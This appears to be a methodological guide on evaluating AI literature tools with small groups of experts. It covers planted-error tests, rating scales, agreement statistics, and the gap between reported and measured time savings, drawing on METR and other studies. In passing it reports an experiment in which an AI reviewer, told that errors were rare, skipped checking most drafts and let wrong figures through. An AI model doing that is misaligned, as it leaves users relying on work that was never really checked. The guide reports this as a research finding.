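Experts are sometimes persuaded by wrong output. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions using an LLM tool that displayed citations. Their accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points. But when the tool was wrong, they were more likely to give up a correct answer if they thought the citations supported the tool. Literature tools almost always show citations, so the planted errors should have plausible citations too. Other supporting material may not protect users either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when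 they came with visual explanations.

The team also has to count false alarms, because a participant who flags everything will catch every error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how to do this in a study of LLMs that judge other AI systems' work on medical records. Ghafouri planted errors in 416 records of that work and compared the judges' verdicts on each faulty record with their verdicts on the correct version. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. If Ghafouri had tested only the faulty records, some of this indiscriminate flagging would have looked like skill at catching errors.

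A team can adapt the design for 12 experts by preparing two versions of a short report on a topic they all know. Each version has the same ten claims, but version A has errors in claims 1 to 5 and version B has errors in claims 6 to 10. Six experts read each version, so every claim is correct for half of them and wrong for the other half. Together, the experts have 60 chances to catch an error and 60 chances to raise a false alarm. If they flag 27 of the planted errors and 9 of the correct claims, they catch 45% of errors with a false alarm rate of 15%.

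This part of the study should not use participants' own materials. A false claim about a participant's project could end up in their paper, and no other participant would have read the correct version for comparison.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, so claims the scorers have already marked as wrong are a good source. Examples might include a reversed result, a number from the wrong table, or a finding credited to the wrong paper. The team can also delete an important paper from a list to see whether anyone notices. It should run the test after the usefulness survey, so that the planted errors don't lower the ratings, and should exclude these errors from the tool's accuracy score.

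Participants in this test believe they are reading genuine output, so the team is deceiving them and needs approval from an ethics board. Before each participant leaves, the moderator should explain that the team changed some of the claims and why it couldn't say so earlier, then show them every change with its correction. The participant should get the corrections in writing, and the team should take back the altered report. The moderator should then ask whether the team may still use the participant's data. Experts may be embarrassed about what they missed, so it helps to explain that the test is about how people use the tool, not their competence. The moderator should also ask participants not to tell colleagues who have yet to take part about the changes.

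The consent form can truthfully warn participants that the output may contain mistakes. This makes the deception milder, but it also makes participants more alert, so they will probably catch more errors in the test than they would at work.

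## Analysing ratings and comments from a small group of experts

Twelve experts who each complete a short survey and an interview produce about a hundred ratings and several hours of comments. The ratings are easy to average, but such a small sample can support only modest conclusions.

### Building and scoring a usefulness scale

A usefulness scale is a set of statements that people rate for agreement, often from 1 to 7. Davis's original scale has six, which ask whether the system makes people faster, better at their job, more productive and more effective, whether it makes the job easier, and whether it is useful overall. Someone who has used a literature tool for an hour can only guess at most of these, so it makes sense to ask about the task they have just done:

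- The tool helped me find papers that I need for this question.
- The summaries helped me decide which papers to read.
- Using the tool improved my answer to this question.
- Overall, the tool was useful for this question.

Each expert's score is the average of their ratings of four statements, so one careless answer has less effect. The team reports the median score, along with the lowest and highest.

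Suppose the 12 scores are 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. The median is 6 and the range is 2 to 7. The median doesn't show that two experts found the tool nearly useless. If they were the only two historians in the study, their low scores may be its most important result. With so few people, a paper can print every score.

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the statements rank people. It is high if those who agree strongly with one statement also tend to agree strongly with the others:

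alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of statements. Suppose the variances of the four statements are 1.2, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, which add up to 4.5, and the variance of the experts' total scores is 12. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4.5/12), or 0.83. If the four ratings were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be only 4.5 and alpha would be 0.

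Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) collected the raw data of 73 studies in which people used software or devices. Alpha averaged 0.81 for standard questionnaires and 0.74 for researchers' own questionnaires. Six of the 20 questionnaires in the second group fell below 0.70, and the lowest was 0.21. This is a good reason to stay close to a published scale.

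A study with 12 experts cannot measure alpha precisely. The 95% interval around the 0.83 in the example runs from about 0.60 to 0.95. Alpha can also be low when the experts agree, because small random differences between their answers can then dominate the calculation. All 12 of HumanStudyProgram's participants, for example, rated its value at 6 or 7.

A high alpha doesn't show that the scale measures usefulness. Four versions of the same sentence would have a very high alpha. Four good statements would also have a very high alpha if the experts rating them differed in how much they believed the tool's summaries, even if all the summaries were wrong.

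### Usefulness, ease of use, satisfaction, trust and intention

Questionnaires often mix several opinions that a team should keep apart.

| Opinion | Sample statement | A high rating is compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The tool improved my answer to this question | A tool that missed half of the relevant papers |
| Ease of use | I could easily change my search | A tool that nobody needs |
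| Satisfaction | Overall, I was satisfied with the tool | Very low expectations |
| Trust | I would rely on a summary without opening the paper | Summaries that are often wrong |
| Intention to use | I will use the tool for my next review | Never opening it again |

The System Usability Scale, which the ResearchCube and Perspicacious studies used, mainly measures ease of use. Its ten statements cover things such as whether the system is complicated, inconsistent or quick to learn, and whether people feel confident using it. None is about whether the output is correct or improves anyone's work. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. A positive statement scores its rating minus 1, a negative one scores 5 minus its rating, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score out of 100.

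NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task feels. Its six questions cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. It suits literature tools because checking citations can be exhausting. The team should report the six answers separately, since the one about performance is a self-assessment and readers could mistake it for a measure of accuracy.

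These labels overlap in practice. MeasuringU's *What Is the Difference Between Ease and Satisfaction?* notes that most of the major standard questionnaires include at least one question about ease. If a team publishes only an overall score, readers therefore cannot tell whether people liked the tool because it helped them or because it was easy to use.

### When people read the same question differently

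Questions about relevance can be more ambiguous than they look. In *Analyzing a practitioner's perspective on relevance of published empirical research*, Tax (2014) tested a 20-question checklist for judging whether software research is relevant to industry. Five people applied it to 24 papers and answered most of the questions with 0, 1 or 2. All five were master's students, including Tax, although Tax calls them practitioners.

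Tax measured agreement among raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.13 to 0.19 across 19 questions.

The students' written comments help explain why. When asked whether a result was useful or relevant "for a specific context", one student checked whether the paper described its participants, and another looked for statements about which larger populations the results applied to. The other three looked for fields of business or science where the result would be useful. The students were also asked whether an experiment used concrete examples or only theoretical models, and one gave the top score in both cases.

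Only two questions meant the same thing to all five students. These questions had the highest kappas, 0.19 and 0.15, which are still low. The students therefore disagreed even when they understood a question the same way, and clearer wording would solve only part of the problem.

Tax concludes that the checklist in its current form is not suitable for measuring relevance. This seems right, but kappa probably exaggerates the disagreement on some questions. For example, kappa was −0.04 on the question about the risks of adopting a technique, which, according to Tax, none of the papers discussed. When nearly every answer should be 0, a few stray answers can bring kappa down to about zero even if the raters almost always agree.

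Differences in how experts interpret a statement are harder to detect in an applicability check, because each expert rates output for a different research question. If one expert rates the tool's usefulness 6 and another rates it 3, the tool may have worked better for the first, or the first may have been thinking of her current project and the second of his whole field. Before the study, the team should ask two or three outsiders to explain each statement in their own words, and should rewrite any statement they interpret differently. During the study, the team can follow each important rating with an open question, such as "What were you thinking of when you chose this number?"

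### What 12 experts can show about everyone else

If all 12 experts find a tool useful, it is tempting to conclude that nearly all researchers would. To see how much disagreement the result leaves room for, suppose that a share p of the population would not find the tool useful. The chance that 12 randomly chosen people include none of them is (1 − p)^12. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

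If none of the 12 experts dislikes the tool, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of the population who dislike it is about 22%. A study of this size could therefore miss all the dissenters even if they made up more than a fifth of the population. One dissenter among the 12 would raise the bound to about 34%. The team would need 59 experts, with no dissenters, to get the bound below 5%.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, but participants are nearly always volunteers. If people who would dislike the tool are half as likely to volunteer as others, a 22% share among volunteers corresponds to 36% of the population. The actual difference in volunteering rates is usually unknown, so it is better to write "all 12 participants found the tool useful" and describe who they were than to estimate a percentage for researchers in general.

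A small group provides much stronger evidence about problems that do occur. If three of the 12 experts could not export their results, the team has found a real problem, even though it can only roughly estimate how common that problem is.

### Errors that come in clusters

Scoring the tool's claims gives a larger sample, but the number of claims can be misleading. Suppose the team checks ten claims from each of 12 experts' reports and finds 18 errors in 120 claims, an error rate of 15%. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval would be

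0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 120)

or about 9% to 21%. But errors within a report tend to occur together, so the real interval is wider.

The intraclass correlation measures this clustering. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within a report than between reports, and 1 if every report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Clustering reduces the amount of information in the sample by a factor called the design effect:

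design effect = 1 + (claims per expert − 1) × intraclass correlation

With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The 120 claims then provide only as much information as about 43 independent claims (120 / 2.8), and the interval widens to about 4% to 26%.

Twelve reports are too few to estimate the intraclass correlation well. A simpler method is to calculate each report's error rate and treat the 12 rates as the data. Suppose four reports have no errors, four have one each, and the others have two, three, four and five. The average is still 15%. The standard deviation of the 12 rates is 16.8 percentage points, so the standard error is 16.8 / √12, or 4.8 points. The interval extends 2.2 standard errors either side of the average (2.2 is the usual multiplier for 12 observations), which again gives about 4% to 26%.

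Because of clustering, a team also gains more from recruiting extra experts than from checking more claims per expert. With the same intraclass correlation of 0.2, checking 20 claims per expert instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only from 43 to 50. Recruiting 12 more experts and checking ten claims from each would raise it to 86.

If twelve experts each rate four summaries, the 48 ratings are not independent, because a generous rater will probably score all four summaries generously.

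### How satisfaction relates to performance

Usability researchers have long disagreed about whether people prefer the systems they perform best with. *Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) compared preference and performance in 57 published studies and found that users preferred the system they had done better with in about three-quarters of cases.

Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) challenged this in *Measuring usability: are effectiveness, efficiency, and satisfaction really correlated?* In their experiment, 87 people solved 20 information retrieval tasks, and their speed had a negligible correlation with the quality of their solutions. According to Hornbæk and Law, the team found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and recommended measuring all three.

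Hornbæk and Law then carried out their own analysis of 73 studies. Two years later, Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, analysed 90 usability tests, largely from software companies. The table shows the main correlations, with the Nielsen and Levy figure as reported by Sauro, in *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*

| Source | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
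|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Levy | Preference and performance | 0.44 |
| Hornbæk and Law | Satisfaction and effectiveness, such as accuracy | 0.16 |
| Hornbæk and Law | People's opinion of their own accuracy and their actual accuracy | 0.22, not significant |
| Sauro and Lewis | Satisfaction rated after each task and task completion | 0.51 |
| Sauro and Lewis | Satisfaction rated at the end of the session and task completion | 0.24 |

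Satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness if the correlation is 0.16 (0.16 squared), and about 26% if it is 0.51. So both sides have some evidence, and the result depends heavily on the task and on when people give their ratings.

The timing of the ratings probably explains part of the difference. Most of Hornbæk and Law's studies measured satisfaction only once or twice per person, and their figure is close to Sauro and Lewis's for ratings at the end of a session. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, also found that the gap between preference and performance can depend on whether people give ratings during or after use. A team should therefore ask for a rating after each task as well as at the end.

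The kind of task matters too. Sauro and Lewis's tests included tasks like creating an expense report or putting paper in a printer, where people can usually see whether they succeeded. Someone searching the literature can't see which papers are missing, so even the ratings that TheoryOn's users gave right after each task were a poor guide to recall.

Sauro later examined 19,576 task attempts. People gave the highest possible rating after 14% of their failures, which Sauro attributes partly to users not realising that they had failed. Of the attempts given the highest rating, 83% had succeeded, only 12 percentage points more than the 71% success rate across all attempts. Low ratings are much more informative, since only 22% of attempts given the lowest rating had succeeded.

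A team could calculate the correlation between ratings and accuracy in its own study, but with 12 experts the estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.83.

### Tests with AI tools

An experiment that predates LLM chatbots shows that people can prefer one version of a tool but perform better with another. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its recommendations by listing the ingredients it had recognised, and the other half by showing four similar meals.

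Sixty-five people saw two kinds of explanation from an AI, one listing ingredients and the other showing similar meals. Most preferred the AI that listed ingredients (63%) and found it more helpful (68%), and they trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals.

The experiment shows that people can prefer the explanation that is worse at helping them catch errors, which is a serious concern for literature tools that display supporting quotations. It doesn't show that people prefer tools that make them worse at a task. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, because people did about equally well with both when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

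Buçinca and colleagues also ran a study in which 11 people thought aloud during the same task, and eight of them preferred the similar meals. They suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. The groups were different and the second was small, but ratings from people who think aloud may not match those from people working normally.

LLM studies have since found similar gaps. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six LLMs to generate an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they read a description that matched their model, oversold it or undersold it. The change in their ratings of usefulness and ease of use correlated at −0.01 with the quality of their work and at 0.47 with whether the model had met their expectations.

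The first correlation may be too low, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, which would obscure a real relationship. The second is less surprising than it seems, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it went up. Still, a moderator who opens the session by describing the tool's impressive benchmark scores may change how experts rate the same tool.

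Schroeder and colleagues found that people who labelled text with an LLM's help thought they better understood the community they were reading about, but they did not fail checks of their understanding significantly more or less often.

A tool's manner also affects how people rate it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed an LLM to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the LLM's final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 60% without the instructions. But people who discussed policy questions with the more accurate version were less satisfied with it (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41) and trusted it less. These participants never saw the factual test, and they may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. The result is most relevant to tools that criticise a researcher's ideas, where a low rating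 might be a reaction to correct criticism.

Ratings can also follow accuracy. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), an LLM assistant adapted its support to the user. People were most accurate (62%) and rated their own performance highest when this adaptation was properly aligned. But a team cannot know in advance whether ratings will follow accuracy for its own tool.

### What ratings are good for

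Ratings are the best evidence about some qualities of a tool that an answer key cannot measure. Two literature tools might find the same papers, but one might make the reviewer open 40 tabs and copy each reference by hand. Only the reviewer can report how tiring this is, whether the output fits the way her team works, and whether she would use the tool again.

These opinions matter because researchers probably won't use a tool they find exhausting, even if it is accurate. Ratings also predict choices reasonably well. In ten of Hornbæk and Law's studies, satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.49 with people's stated preference between systems, much higher than its correlation with effectiveness.

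Low ratings deserve particular attention because an expert who gives a tool 2 out of 7 has usually run into a specific problem. A short follow-up question can reveal what it was.

### Coding the comments

Coding means labelling each comment with the point it makes so that the team can compare participants. Two people, at least one from outside the development team, can each read three transcripts and draft a list of labels. They agree on a definition and an example for each label, then code two more transcripts separately and rewrite any definitions they applied differently. They can then code the full set, including the transcripts they started with.

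The team should count people, not comments. One enthusiastic expert might mention speed nine times in an hour, and this is still one person's opinion. It should also separate points that participants raised themselves from those they agreed with when the interviewer asked. For 12 experts, the results might look like this:

| Point | Raised it unprompted | Agreed when asked | Said the opposite | Did not discuss it |
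|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool found a relevant paper I did not know | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| I could not tell why a paper was on the list | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

"Eight of 12 participants reported finding a new paper, three of them only when asked" is much more informative than "most participants discovered new papers", although both are true. The four people who did not discuss finding new papers should not be counted as disagreeing, because they may never have considered the question.

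A negative case is a participant who does not fit the pattern. After drafting a finding, the coders should reread the transcripts for people who contradict it. In Buçinca and colleagues' think-aloud study, most participants trusted the similar meals more and found them easier to understand, which suggests that people trust explanations they understand. But one participant found the similar meals easier to understand and still considered the ingredient lists more trustworthy. This one case is enough to show that people can find one explanation easier to understand and trust another more.

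The coders should also compare what participants said with what they did. Many participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study said that seeing similar meals made errors easier to spot, yet they accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations when shown those meals. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how many said this, although they give exact counts for preferences.

Quotations should reflect how many experts held each view. If four of 12 experts criticised the summaries, about two of six quotations on the summaries should be critical. Criticisms should appear in the main text, whereas the TheoryOn study reported them only in an appendix.

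## Comparing reported time savings with measured time

Experts who like a research tool often say that it saved them time. Suppose a researcher uses one to summarise 30 papers in two hours and says it saved her six. She is guessing that the same summaries would have taken eight hours without the tool. She can't test that guess by summarising the papers again, because she now knows what they say.

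She could also be wrong about the two hours if she forgets time spent waiting, rewriting prompts and checking summaries. And without the tool, she might not have summarised all 30 papers. At 16 minutes each, she might have stopped after eight, which would have taken about two hours. In that case the tool gave her 22 more summaries, which may be valuable, but it didn't save her any time.

### When developers got the direction wrong

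*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' time estimates with recorded times. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They logged their working time and usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

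The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Logged times | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

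The participants' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later logged, whether or not they used AI. They could tell a long task from a short one but misjudged how AI would affect the time a task took.

The evidence that AI slowed the developers down is weaker than the evidence that they misjudged its effect. Becker and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the data with a method better suited to a small group of participants and got an interval that just includes zero. But even if AI made no difference to the developers' speed, they were wrong to think it had made them 20% faster.

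The screen recordings help explain where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts and wait for output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for the AI to contribute. A researcher who tries a literature tool on her own specialism likewise already knows the material well.

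The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers today.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

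METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

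An experiment can miss a large time saving if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%, but if she submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the measured saving will be zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates are likely too low, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

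Studies of research tools will have the same problem. A systematic reviewer who is used to an LLM may refuse to screen 3,000 abstracts by hand for a study. One solution is to let all participants use AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI, but a team whose participants already use a chatbot may not need to know that.

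### Speed and value in a survey

*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, May 2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

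Reported and measured time savings can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken much longer without AI but isn't very important to her project. The 30 summaries at the start of this section have the same problem. To find out whether a tool frees up time, a team should therefore ask first what participants would have done without it, and then how long that would have taken.

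METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Two questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they had learned to distrust their impressions. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change.

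### When people underestimate the saving

People can also save more time than they think. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial in which freelance programmers all wrote the same simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, but on average they estimated their productivity gain at about 35%.

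The two percentages may not be on the same scale. Taking 56% less time means producing about 127% more per hour. If the programmers meant that they produced 35% more per hour, they thought they had saved only 26% of their time. They underestimated the saving either way, but by very different amounts. A team can avoid this ambiguity by asking users to estimate their time in minutes.

Lobentanzer attributes the contrast with METR's trial to the difference in tasks. The Copilot users did a short, self-contained exercise, while METR's developers worked on large projects with a long history. This explanation is plausible, although the trials also differed in their participants and tools. Teams have no standard correction to apply to their participants' estimates.

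Users' reports can also be roughly right on average without showing which individuals saved time. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians using software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Most of them (86.5%) thought they were spending less time on documentation. Heavier use was associated with slightly less time, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point increase in use. But there was no overall association between physicians' belief that they had saved time and whether they had. A team with similar data could not use such reports to identify who benefits from its tool.

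### Predicted and actual time on simple tasks

Two papers from May 2026 suggest where such estimates go wrong. Both are by the same team: Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, with 1,237 participants, and Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, with 2,691 across three studies. One group of people predicted how long short tasks would take, such as adding two numbers or editing a text, and another group did them with or without a chatbot. These are the average times in the larger paper:

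| | Predicted (seconds) | Actual (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The measured time saving was not statistically significant, and people were ten seconds slower with AI on the easier tasks. The smaller paper has the same pattern. People predicted their unaided times well but underestimated their times with AI by nearly a minute.

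The papers probably report separate samples, since their timings and some of the harder tasks differ. For example, participants had to name five Olympic medallists in one paper and ten in the other. But the designs are nearly identical, so the second paper confirms the first less strongly than a study by another team would.

People estimated the time without AI well, which is a little surprising because a user never observes it. They misjudged the time with AI. They spent about 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds reading the answers, and seem to have expected much less. A team can correct this kind of mistake by timing the session. However, the participants were not domain experts, and most adults know roughly how long it takes to edit a paragraph, whereas very few researchers could say within a few hours how long it would take to search an unfamiliar literature by hand.

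Using AI did not correct the illusion. In the third study of the larger paper, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than people who had worked alone to think AI would be faster for the next tasks. They also chose it more often (44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7%).

Yu and colleagues suggest that participants may have overestimated the time they saved partly because AI made the tasks feel easier. In the smaller paper, people using AI reported 0.61 points less effort on a seven-point scale, although they took just as long. Saving effort is a real benefit, but a team should ask about it separately, or participants may report it as time saved.

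### Thirteen climate scientists

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), thirteen climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to write a report on the stability of a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents. They went through 104 versions over five weeks and logged 46 hours and 33 minutes in the tool. In a survey afterwards, all of them said AI had made the work at least two to three times as fast, and four said more than ten times. They estimated that a comparable report would normally take between 100 and just over 200 hours.

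These answers are not very consistent. Dividing 100 to 200 hours by 46.5 gives a speed-up of 2.2 to 4.3 times. A speed-up of more than ten times would mean the report normally takes over 465 hours. The four scientists may have been thinking only of their own sections, or of tasks like drafting, but the survey responses aren't enough to tell which.

The logged time is incomplete too, because it leaves out work done outside the tool, such as offline proofreading. If each scientist had spent three more hours reading papers elsewhere, the total would be about 85 hours, and the speed-up over a 100-hour report would be only 1.2 times. Buck and colleagues say that the log is an approximation and that their single experiment had no group working without AI. The scientists also co-wrote the paper, so they were not independent evaluators of the tool.

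The assistant quite likely still saved time, because the users are experienced at writing such reports and none of them thought it didn't. However, the study cannot show how much time it saved.

### Why checking and missed errors belong in the account

The climate scientists spent some of their 46 hours correcting the assistant. They contradicted its draft's claim of a "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening. They also lowered from medium to low the confidence that humans had caused the weakening. A less careful group could have left both statements in and finished sooner.

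Lijo makes the same point with an example of two analysts who each have to write a short brief using figures from three companies' accounts. Writing it by hand takes 90 minutes. The first analyst checks an AI draft against the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first by skipping the check, which leaves two errors in the brief.

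Checking also limits how much time a tool can save. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of models on professional tasks, it described frontier models as roughly 100 times as fast as experts. Lijo points out that the experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert reviews everything, even a model that answers instantly and perfectly can make the work at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109).

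To weigh time against errors, Lijo calculates a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra missed errors per task

Suppose extracting data from a paper takes 60 minutes by hand and 40 minutes with a tool, including checking. Suppose also that independent scorers find a serious error in 4% of the tables people filled in by hand and 9% of those filled in with the tool. The tool saves 20 minutes per paper and adds 0.05 serious errors, so it breaks even if each added error leads to 20/0.05, or 400, minutes of lost work.

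If a co-author usually catches the error before submission and it takes three hours to fix, the extra errors add 0.05 × 180, or 9 minutes of work per paper, and the tool still saves 11 minutes. But if the error reaches a published meta-analysis and takes 40 hours to fix, the extra errors add 120 minutes per paper, and the team loses 100 minutes on every paper it extracts with the tool. The same tool could therefore be worth using for a quick overview of a field but not for a clinical guideline.

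Lijo applies the formula to an experiment with management consultants, on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got it right. A study that only timed them would have reported a 30% saving. But GPT-4 was worth using only if someone could find and fix a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, the break-even point.

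People may check less if they think a tool is more accurate than it is. Lijo tested this on an AI model that reviewed drafts, not on people. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, 30%, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts and left a wrong figure in 9 of the 40. If human experts react similarly, a moderator who praises a tool's accuracy could make participants faster but more often wrong.

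An error often creates work for someone other than the person who saved the time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied programming work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers became more productive, but colleagues took longer to review their code and sent more of it back for revision. For a literature review, the extra work might fall on a co-author or peer reviewer, whose time a study session would not record.

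### Timing a small study

To measure time, a team can borrow most of its method from the METR trial. Participants list their research questions and estimate how long each will take with and without the tool. The team then assigns the tool at random. Timing stops when the participant has an answer they would be willing to use in their own work, so it includes waiting and checking. At the end, participants estimate how much time the tool saved, and the team compares their estimates with the recorded times. Scorers who don't know which tool the participant used should also count the errors in the finished work.

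With 12 experts, even a careful study can detect only a very large difference in task time. Lijo calculates that METR's 246 tasks were enough to reliably detect a change of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would have taken around 1,350. If 12 experts complete two tasks each and their times vary as much as those of METR's developers, the tool would have to roughly halve or double task time for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

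Most small studies will therefore have to rely partly on what participants say about time. This is acceptable if the wording makes the source of the number clear, as in "participants estimated that the tool saved them a median of three hours" rather than "the tool saved a median of three hours." It also helps to ask participants how they arrived at their estimates, because someone who did a similar search by hand last month and wrote down the hours has a much better basis for an estimate than someone who has never done one.

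## How user preferences and accuracy benchmarks for research tools differ

An accuracy benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare tools without involving users. A team could quote a published benchmark score instead of measuring accuracy itself. Quoting a score costs the team nothing, and the benchmark covers far more questions than 12 experts could.

Benchmarks and users sometimes rank the same tools differently. Users may prefer a less accurate tool, or the benchmark may leave out something that experts need. To tell which has happened, the team has to know how the benchmark calculates its scores.

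### How a benchmark scores a cited report

ScholarQA-CS2 tests deep research systems on questions that real users have asked about computer science. It belongs to a larger set of tests, *AstaBench* (2025). Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, explain how it works. An LLM acts as the judge. It reads each report and scores it on four measures:

- answer recall, the share of the points a good answer should make that the report does make
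- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Another LLM lists the points a good answer should make, with no human involvement. The overall score is the average of the four measures.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims and has 50 citations. If 25 of the citations support their claims, citation precision is 50%. If 16 of the claims have full support, citation recall is 40%. The report could still get the same overall score as one with much better citations:

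| Measure | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 90% | 60% |
| Answer relevance | 95% | 75% |
| Citation precision | 50% | 70% |
| Citation recall | 40% | 70% |
| Overall | 69% | 69% |

A reader who wants a quick overview of a new field might prefer report A, but one who plans to repeat the claims in a paper would be better off with report B. *AstaBench* reports an overall score of 79.4 for OpenAI Deep Research on this benchmark, but that score alone doesn't show how many of the tool's citations were wrong.

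Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, score quality and citations separately. Experts wrote their 100 tasks, which cover 22 fields. For each task, an LLM judge draws up criteria under four headings (comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability). It then gives points to the report and to a reference report on the same task:

quality score = 100 × report's points / (report's points + reference's points)

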